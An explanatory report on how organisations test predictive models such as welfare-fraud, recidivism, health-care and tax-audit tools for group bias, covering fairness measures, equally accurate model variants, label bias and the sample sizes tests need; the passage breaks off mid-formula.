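# Testing predictive models for bias before deployment and choosing among variants

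## What is tested before deployment, and why there are variants to choose from

Testing a predictive model for bias before deployment means measuring how its decisions and mistakes differ between groups of people. Such models estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Developers can usually build many versions of a model that predict about equally well, and those versions often treat groups differently. Testing therefore helps an organisation choose among versions as well as approve or reject a single one.

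### From features to a decision

A predictive model combines features, the recorded facts about a case, into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The city of Amsterdam built a model that scored welfare applications on 15 features and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Some systems use more than one threshold. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 features, of which 20 are fixed (such as the age at which a person's criminal activity began) and 23 can change (such as level of education), to estimate the risk that a person will re-enter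 prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Thresholds divide the scores into low, medium and high risk, and prison staff consider the risk level in evaluations that inform parole decisions.

Developers usually set the weight of each feature with a training program rather than by hand. The program uses past cases with known outcomes, the training data, to find weights that would have predicted those outcomes well. The threshold is a separate choice that depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows that when the score is a true probability, the best threshold is one half if wrongful flags and missed cases are equally harmful, and higher if wrongful flags are worse. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but misses more real cases, because the scores of people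 with and without the outcome overlap.

None of Amsterdam's 15 features referred explicitly to gender or racial background, but leaving out such attributes gives limited protection against bias. *Classification* explains that many features correlate slightly with group membership and together can identify a person's group with high accuracy, so a model may reconstruct a sensitive attribute it was not given. Testers therefore have to compare the model's outputs across groups to find out whether it treats them alike.

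### Counting errors by group

The basic tool is the confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by the model's prediction and the actual outcome. Suppose a welfare office tests a model on 300 past applications, 200 from group A and 100 from group B, and already knows which led to an overpayment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, overpayment (true positive) | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged, no overpayment (false positive) | 20 | 15 |
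| Not flagged, overpayment (false negative) | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, no overpayment (true negative) | 140 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

Every common measure of group fairness is a ratio of some of these counts, and the measures differ mainly in which people the denominator includes.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group that truly has the outcome | 40/200 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
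| Selection rate: share of the group that the model flags | 50/200 = 25% | 45/100 = 45% |
| False positive rate: wrongful flags among people without the outcome | 20/160 = 12.5% | 15/60 = 25% |
| False negative rate: missed cases among people with the outcome | 10/40 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
| False positive share: wrongful flags among everyone in the group | 20/200 = 10% | 15/100 = 15% |
| False discovery rate: wrongful flags among the people flagged | 20/50 = 40% | 15/45 = 33% |

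The selection-rate gap, also called demographic disparity, is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 20 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio compares rates of *favourable* decisions. In a fraud check, the favourable decision is not being selected. The rates are 75% for group A and 55% for group B, so the ratio is 55/75, or 0.73. In a hiring model, selection is the favourable decision, so the ratio uses the selection rates. Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" benchmark from US federal guidelines on employee selection. The agency behind those guidelines approved a rule rescinding them in December 2026, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

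On these figures, group B fares worse by selection rate, false positive rate and false positive share. Group A fares worse by false discovery rate, because flags on its members are more often wrong. The two groups are level on false negatives. Measures also conflict in real models. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the first version of Amsterdam's model had a selection rate of 53% for non-Dutch applicants against 35% for Dutch ones, a false positive rate of 44% against 26%, and a false positive share of 18% against 14%. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, at 40% against 33% for non-Dutch ones. Such conflicts are generally unavoidable when base rates differ, so an organisation has to decide which measure matters for its case.

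Overall accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, shows none of this. The model in the table is right in 245 of 300 cases, or 82%. Flagging nobody would be right in 220 cases, or 73%, but would catch no overpayments. Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate for people released in 2019. Only 29% of those people returned to prison, so predicting that nobody would return would have been about 71% accurate. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who did return.

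### Two models with the same accuracy

Models with the same accuracy can also treat groups very differently. For example, a sample might contain two groups of 50 people, with 20 in each group who truly have the outcome. Two models could each classify 80 of the 100 people correctly.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
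| False positives | 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| False negatives | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 47% | 27% | 27% |

Both models flag 52 people, catching 36 of the 40 real cases and wrongly flagging 16 people, so every statistic computed from the pooled confusion matrix is the same for both. But the gap in selection rates between groups is 24 percentage points under model 1 and zero under model 2. Model 2 makes as many mistakes in total as model 1 but distributes them differently, wrongly flagging six more members of group A.

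In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude that a disparity is not always necessary for accuracy, which bears on the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives. They also show that group sizes and base rates limit the room for choice. A model that made no mistakes on the 300 welfare applications would flag 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so its selection-rate gap would have to be 20 percentage points. Equally accurate models can differ in how they treat groups only because they make mistakes on different cases.

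### What can vary

A variant is any version of a model or its settings that an organisation could deploy for the same task. The developer may add or drop features, train on a different sample of past cases, or switch model families, for instance from a weighted sum to a set of decision trees. Many training programs also use random numbers to set initial weights or shuffle the data, so changing only the seed, the arbitrary number that starts the random sequence, can produce a different model. Changing the threshold also creates a variant and requires no retraining.

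Changing the prediction target is a larger step. A welfare office could predict any overpayment or only large ones, and the two models would flag different people. Their accuracy figures would not be comparable because the models would be predicting different outcomes, so the office would need a reason other than accuracy to choose one target over the other.

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort such choices by how much the developer knows about their effects. Adding a penalty for unequal treatment of groups is an intentional choice, adopting a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task is a conventional one, and picking a random seed is an arbitrary one. Most real choices mix all three. Developers generally discover the effect of an arbitrary choice only by training several models and comparing them.

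Changing the numerical precision of a finished model can change whether it passes a bias test. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model with 24 billion parameters classify people from census records as employed or not, first with 32-bit numbers and then in an 8-bit configuration of the kind companies use to cut running costs. The 8-bit version selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The selection-rate gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model went from failing to passing under the study's 5-point tolerance. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer, and when they made both versions select the same number of people, it failed too. Smaller changes had much smaller effects. On a second language model, they changed only the precision of the multiplications, not the stored weights. This flipped about 40 of some 204,000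 decisions and changed no verdict in the main tests. These results suggest testing the configuration that will actually run and keeping a record of it.

### Model multiplicity

In 2001, the statistician Breiman pointed out that many different models can reach similar error rates on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for all models of a given kind whose error is within a stated margin of the best model's. If the best model errs in 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that kind with an error rate of at most 21%.

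The term "model multiplicity" and much of the argument about fairness come from Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*. They distinguish models that make different predictions for the same person from models that make the same predictions in different ways. As an example of the second kind, they cite two credit models that agreed on every applicant, although a decision was explained by gender in one and by income and tax payments in the other. Their account assumes the prediction target is already set, so it covers fewer variants than an organisation may have to choose from.

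Black and colleagues see both an opportunity and a difficulty in having equally accurate models to choose from. A developer can look for a fairer model without giving up accuracy. But a rejected applicant can ask why the bank used a model that turned her down when an equally accurate one would have accepted her, and the bank can't justify its choice by accuracy. Choosing at random also carries a risk. Singh and Castillo cite *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), a theoretical study of Rashomon sets, for the point that a model drawn at random from the set may discriminate considerably more than the least discriminatory one in it.

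How many people would get a different answer from a different variant has to be measured. Two models that are each wrong about 20 people in 100 disagree about nobody if they make the same mistakes, and about 40 people if their mistakes never overlap. When Singh and Castillo assembled 78 models for the Catalan prisons, two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of the people. The disagreements clustered near the threshold. Earlier work on other data, including data from the American recidivism tool COMPAS, frequently found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest this is because they had kept only models that met extra requirements, including similarly low disparities in error rates. Their 91% therefore describes agreement among models already chosen to be alike in fairness, and doesn't show that looking for fairer variants is pointless.

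More accurate models do not reliably reduce multiplicity. Black and colleagues argue that more complex models, while often more accurate, are also more sensitive to arbitrary details of training, so multiplicity can grow as accuracy improves. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of clinical prediction, found instead that extra capacity that raised accuracy reduced the conflicts between models. Both can be true, because Black and colleagues also prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, and they expect divergence only where added complexity brings added variability. A developer can't tell from an accuracy figure whether multiplicity is growing or shrinking.

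### Ordinary tests and stress tests

The usual way to test a model is to split the available records at random, train on one part and measure performance on the rest, the held-out data. The test uses held-out data because a flexible model can memorise its training cases. As Laufer and colleagues note, a model that answers each case by copying the most similar past case scores perfectly on the cases it has stored. That score does not predict how well the model will do on new cases. A weakness of the random split is that both parts come from the same places, years and equipment, with the same mix of people.

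D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, then compared them on something the ordinary test on held-out data did not measure. One set recognised skin conditions from photographs. Its overall performance was stable from seed to seed, but performance on particular skin types varied more than the ordinary test would have suggested (D'Amour and Heller, 2021, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*). The seed determined which models did worse on a given skin type; nobody had chosen them. Fifty general image classifiers had practically the same accuracy on standard photographs, but their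 accuracy on some sets of blurred or otherwise degraded photographs varied by orders of magnitude more.

As a remedy, they propose stress tests, which use data or conditions chosen to differ from those the model was trained on. Testers can score each subgroup separately, as with the skin types, so that a large group's results cannot mask a small group's. They can also try the model in a new setting, such as on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, or change one detail of a case (a "he" to a "she" in a sentence about someone's job) and see whether the prediction changes. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have since run such tests in medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction. A stress test covers only the differences its designers thought to include, so a model that performs evenly across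 skin types may still fail on images from a new camera.

### The order of the work

An organisation first decides which harm it wants to avoid and which measure captures it, then assembles test data with enough people in each group. Next it stress-tests the model across places, periods and conditions of use, produces variants, selects one, and runs a trial of it before full deployment. Legal duties apply to several of these steps. The organisation chooses the measure first because, as the welfare example shows, someone who picks it after seeing the results can often find one that makes the preferred variant look fair.

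## Deciding which harm, outcome and fairness measure to test

Predictive models can harm people by wrongly flagging them or by overlooking them. A welfare office that wrongly flags an honest claimant puts her through an investigation, and a hospital whose model overlooks a sick patient denies him extra care. A test that counts only wrongful flags would miss the second harm. Before testing, an organisation therefore has to decide which mistakes matter, which groups to compare, what outcome the model should predict and what the alternative to the model is.

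### Matching the measure to the decision

When a flag leads to a punishment, the argument for testing the false positive rate is that it measures how often the model flags people who did nothing wrong. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) works through a simple rule in which judges give the maximum sentence to everyone a model rates as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the gap is 20 percentage points and the sentences differ by 12 months, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve 2.4 months longer on average.

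There are also reasons to test other measures. If the false discovery rate is equal across groups, a flag is equally reliable evidence in each, which matters to the official who acts on it. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, measures how much wrongful investigation a whole community bears. The selection rate matters when even a justified flag does harm. For example, a US tax audit of the poorest taxpayers typically freezes their refunds while it lasts, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

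When a model flags people for help, the harmful mistake is missing someone who needs it. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points to the false negative rate for such uses. This rate also suits lending if the model predicts repayment, because a false negative then means refusing someone who would have repaid. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) objects that equal rates across groups can leave an earlier unfairness in place. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay a loan, and a measure that covers only those who can repay leaves out those who can't because of that discrimination.

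When places are scarce, giving one person a place means denying it to another. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing. Its administrators want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students without unfairly passing over those who badly need help. Suppose the school has 60 places and two groups of 500 students, with 200 at risk in group A and 100 in group B. Equal selection rates mean 30 places for each group. If every place goes to a student at risk, the school misses 85% of the at-risk students in group A and 70% of those in group B. To equalise these rates while keeping the 30–30 split, it would have to give at least 15 of group B's places to students who are not at risk. A 40–20 split would equalise them with every place going to a student at risk, but the school would then select 8% of group A and 4% of group B.

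Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

### Which groups, and how large a gap

Analysts usually take the majority group as the reference, and that choice can determine whether a model passes a fairness test. The four-fifths benchmark, as Kusner and Loftus describe it, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a hiring model selects 45% of the majority, 50% of a second group and 38% of a third. The third group's adverse impact ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, which fails the benchmark. If the majority were the reference, the ratio would be 38/45, or 0.84, which would pass.

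Testers must also choose between comparing whole groups and comparing people in similar circumstances. Chouldechova studied COMPAS recidivism scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were 1.72 times as high. Which figure to use depends on what the adjustment removes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, adjusting for prior record hides part of the disparity.

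How large a gap looks depends heavily on how it is measured. Elzayn and colleagues simulated a rule for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low-paid workers. The rule would audit 2.84% of Black claimants and 1.09% of others. The difference of 1.75 percentage points looks small, given that Bell and colleagues think differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates could be satisfactory in some settings. The adverse impact ratio, which compares rates of the favourable decision (not being audited), is 0.98, close to parity. Yet the rule would audit Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others. When a burden is rare, the ratio of the unfavourable rates shows the disparity far more clearly than the other two measures.

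It also helps to express a gap in error rates as the number of people affected. If a group contains 100,000 honest claimants, a false positive rate five percentage points above another group's means 5,000 extra wrongful investigations. No general threshold can replace an office's judgement about whether that is acceptable. An office might accept the extra investigations if each is a letter asking for a missing document, but not if payments stop during the investigation.

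### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that equal reliability made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

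Her argument uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct, and the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of true cases that the model flags. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate, and TPR is one minus the false negative rate.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome is true of pN people, and the model catches TPR × pN of them. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

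FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If a model has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must differ between them. For example, a model with a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both groups would have a false positive rate of about 0.26 in the group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 in the group with a base rate of 0.3.

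| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 350 | 210 |
| Of these, caught (60%) | 210 | 126 |
| All flags (70% of them right) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 54 |
| People without the outcome | 350 | 490 |
| False positive rate | 90/350 = 26% | 54/490 = 11% |

Group 1 has more true cases, so it gets more correct flags. It also gets more wrong flags, because these are in fixed proportion to the correct ones. Since Group 1 has fewer people without the outcome, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

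### What the theorem rules out

The theorem excludes one combination. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model cannot have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Bell and colleagues give the two usual exceptions, which are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The algebra also allows a model that misses some cases but never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups. (A model whose flags are all wrong escapes as well, though nobody would want it.)

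An organisation can still equalise two of the three measures and let the third differ, though the drawbacks depend on the data. Chouldechova calculated that matching COMPAS's PPV and false positive rate for Black defendants to those for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

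Narrowing one gap need not widen another. Suppose an older model caught 210 of the 350 true cases in group 1 and wrongly flagged 140 people, while in group 2 it caught 105 of 210 and wrongly flagged 49. The gaps between the groups would be 30 percentage points in false positive rates, 10 in false negative rates and 8 in PPV. Replacing it with the model in the table would cut the false positive gap to about 15 points and eliminate the other two.

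The gaps on all three measures can also be small at once. If a better model still caught 60% of true cases in each group but wrongly flagged only 40 people in group 1 and 33 in group 2, the false positive rates would be 11.4% and 6.7%, and the PPVs 84% and 79%. Every gap would be under five points, despite the difference in base rates. This is harder to achieve with a less accurate model. If it caught the same share of cases but had false positive rates of 20% and 15%, the PPVs would be 75% and 63%, a gap of 12 points.

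Bell and colleagues found large sets of models that equalised all three measures to within a small margin. In their experiments on five datasets, such models could be easier to find when there were fewer places to allocate. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of trained models and improved several conflicting measures together with little loss of performance. An organisation that knows its base rates can therefore check how severe the conflict is in its own case before giving up on a measure.

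### The prediction target as the first variant

All of these measures depend on the recorded outcome, which may differ from the outcome that matters. COMPAS researchers count rearrests, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicted arrest perfectly would flag people in the first group 1.5 times as often as people in the second, and testing it against arrest records would show no errors.

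Researchers call it label bias when the recorded outcome, or label, differs systematically from the true one. Changing the target can change which people's predictions count as mistakes, so it makes sense to compare targets before comparing models that predict the same target.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for the extra care.

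The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to spending. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care.

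The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, not from a retrained model. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) instead attribute the whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

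Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target in a separate experiment. They trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data, changing only the outcome they were trained to predict, and examined the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
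| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though this effect was much smaller than the simulated one. Each model performed best on the outcome it was trained to predict. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. In a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, this combined target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

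In US tax audits, the choice of target can reverse the racial gap in who is selected. The audit rule described above predicts how much a claimant has overclaimed in refundable credits, which resembles the tax authority's publicly stated aim. Elzayn and colleagues instead had a model predict all underreported tax. With the number of audits held fixed, it selected Black claimants less often than others, by 1.3 percentage points. The claimants who underreported the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Under this model, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited, and each costs about $370 to audit, against $23 for other returns in the programme. The extra tax detected would still exceed the extra cost.

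Label bias can also mislead a developer who is choosing features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, since each was more likely to end in arrest. But a model that predicts arrests from both record and area will rate that person as the higher risk. Adding the area improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime, and a test on held-out arrest records will show only the improvement. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels harmed fairness most in datasets where the features strongly revealed group membership.

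*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than one it must not predict. Coston tested a model that used law students' admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. For 91% of students in the test data, the model's recalibrated scores predicted race with less error than they predicted grades or bar-exam results. That figure probably overstates the problem because 93% of the students were white, and even a model that ignored every feature could predict race with little error for most of them.

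A second statistic is less sensitive to this imbalance but still concerning. The model ranked a randomly chosen white student above a non-white one 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time. Coston argues that developers should reconsider their choice of target when a model fails her test, although failure alone does not prove that the target is wrong.

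### What to compare the model with

Whether a model would make matters worse depends on what would happen without it, which a gap between groups does not show. Staff might decide alone, an existing model might stay in use, or the organisation might select nobody. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every audit of a consequential system should state what would happen without automation.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared their models with doctors' decisions. Of the patients enrolled in the care programme, 19.2% were Black. Filling the same number of places at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. The doctors had therefore corrected little of the bias, and a plan that relied on them to correct it would have failed. However,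 they had seen the algorithm's scores, so we cannot tell from this comparison whom they would have chosen without it.

Comparisons with human decisions often have to rely on selection rates. An office knows whom its staff investigated, but not how many of the people they did not investigate had been overpaid, so it cannot calculate the staff's false positive or false negative rates. Elzayn and colleagues avoided this problem by using nearly 72,000 audits that the tax authority had conducted on a random sample of taxpayers for research.

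They also compared the model with a hypothetical perfect predictor. If the tax authority knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest cases, the audit rate for Black claimants would be 1.08 percentage points higher than for others. The gap was 1.75 points under the trained model and 1.96 in the authority's actual audits. So about three fifths of the trained model's gap came from the choice of target. Better prediction could remove the rest, but closing the whole gap while keeping the target would mean selecting cases less accurately.

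### Writing the choices down first

In practice, targets change during a project. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they built targets from whatever data they had. They weighed validity against simplicity, predictability, resource needs and how well the target would work in other settings. If one target proved too hard to predict, they might swap in another. This can rescue a useful project, but each swap gives the team another chance to pick a flattering result.

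Coston's analysis of COMPAS shows that a result can depend on which tests were planned. She specified two tests in advance: whether the scores predicted rearrest better than they predicted being under 25, and whether they predicted rearrest better than they predicted race. Running two tests gives a model two chances to pass by luck, so she required the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the model has the flaw.) The race test gave 0.0255 and failed. It would have passed if she had run both tests but reported only that one, against the usual standard of 0.05. She advises developers who might try fairness-adjusted models as a remedy to list them as candidates before the first test.

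The record can be short. A welfare office might write that it most wants to avoid investigating honest claimants, so it will compare false positive rates and also report false discovery rates. It would name the groups and the reference group, define an overpayment, and list the other definitions it considered. It might then limit the gap to three percentage points, require that no group's rate exceed another's by more than a quarter, and compare selection rates with those of its caseworkers last year. It would also state its performance tolerance, the accuracy it is willing to give up for a smaller gap. If the definition of an overpayment later proves unworkable, the office can change it, provided it dates the change and notes which results it had already seen.

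## Assembling test data with enough people in each group

Once an organisation has set a limit on the gap it will accept, it needs enough test cases to tell whether a model exceeds that limit. A dataset of many thousands of records may include only a few dozen people from the group most at risk. It may also lack information on who belongs to that group, or on how some people's cases would have turned out.

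### How many people a test needs

A false positive rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance. Suppose the true rates are 20% in group A and 25% in group B. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 people without the outcome.

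The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Telling 20% from 22.5% takes about 4,200 people per group.

If people without the outcome make up 70% of group B, the test needs about 1,560 members of the group. If group B is 5% of the population, a random sample needs roughly 31,000 records to include that many. Telling false negative rates of 20% and 25% apart would take about 73,000 records, because only the 30% of the group with the outcome would count.

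An organisation can reduce these numbers. The formula assumes groups of equal size, but a random sample would contain 19 times as many people from group A. If the test uses all of them, its estimate of group A's rate is almost exact, and about 17,600 records are enough. An organisation that knows who belongs to each group can instead draw 1,560 people from each, or about 3,100 in total. It can also add records from other sites or years, at the risk that those people differ from the people the model will be used on.

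A test with too few people usually misses the gap, and overstates it when it finds one. If each group had 100 people without the outcome, a test would detect the five-point gap only about 14% of the time. The measured gap would have to reach about 12 points, more than twice its true size, to be statistically significant.

For the same reason, "no significant difference" is weak evidence of fairness. A more informative test is whether the whole confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, lies within the organisation's limit. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own system for approving medical treatment in advance, used this test with a limit of five percentage points in either direction. If both groups' true rates were 20%, such a test would need about 1,350 people per group to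 have an 80% chance of passing.

Pass-or-fail results are also more likely to change when their intervals include the limit. When Zhang and Chu changed the numerical settings of their models, 6 of the 17 results whose intervals included the limit switched between pass and fail, compared with none of the 43 whose intervals excluded it.

### Combinations of groups

Separate tests by race and by sex can both pass while a model treats some combinations of the two very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, the selection rates are:

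| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This problem can also arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard training methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common techniques for making models fairer often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

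Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes can define 262,144 (2¹⁸) groups. Kearns and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in computer science, that no fast method can be guaranteed to find a badly treated group in every dataset. Testers can still train a simple model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it predicts them well, the people it picks out form a group that the original model treats differently. Testers then need to measure the gap again on fresh data, because such a wide search will turn up some groups that look badly treated by chance.

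Their definition of fairness multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This keeps chance results in tiny groups from determining whether a model passes, but it also allows large harms to small groups. With a limit of 0.005, a model could select members of a group that makes up 1% of the population at a rate 40 percentage points below average and still pass, because 0.01 × 0.4 is 0.004.

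### Small groups and false alarms

Groups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 from the hospital records of American diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups defined by race, sex and age band, eight had fewer than 10 members and nearly half had fewer than 25. At six in 5,000, it would take more than 900,000 records to find 1,090 Hispanic women over 80.

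Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's refusal rate must be, given its size, for a test to show that the model disadvantages it. Suppose a model refuses half of all applicants, including all four members of one group. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is too often to meet the 5% standard.

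Auditors often set a minimum group size, but the usual minimums are low. Zhang and Chu required at least 30 people with the outcome and 30 without it before comparing error rates. One of their comparisons used 43 hospital readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another. The margin of error for a rate based on 31 cases can be as large as 18 percentage points. It may have been larger here because the 31 readmissions came from only 24 patients.

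Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats all 32 groups identically and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testers should expect 1.6 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 81% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But telling a rate of 20% from one of 25% then requires about 2,200 people per group instead of 1,090. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. Comparing many models produces chance results in the same way.

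Measures that summarize differences across many groups also exaggerate those differences, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. If a model were truly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and each group had 50 people, the best and worst measured accuracies would typically differ by more than 25 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues suggest calculating the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce. In this example, chance produces a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032, so subtracting it leaves about zero. They also tested a model that predicts income from US census records. Its true positive rates appeared to vary by race and by age, but after applying a correction, the researchers could not rule out that the rates were equal.

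### What pooled estimates buy and assume

Testers often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide the people most affected. They can instead estimate a small group's rate partly from the results for other groups. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a survey method from 1979 that combines a group's own rate with the rate a statistical model predicts for it:

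estimate = γ × own rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

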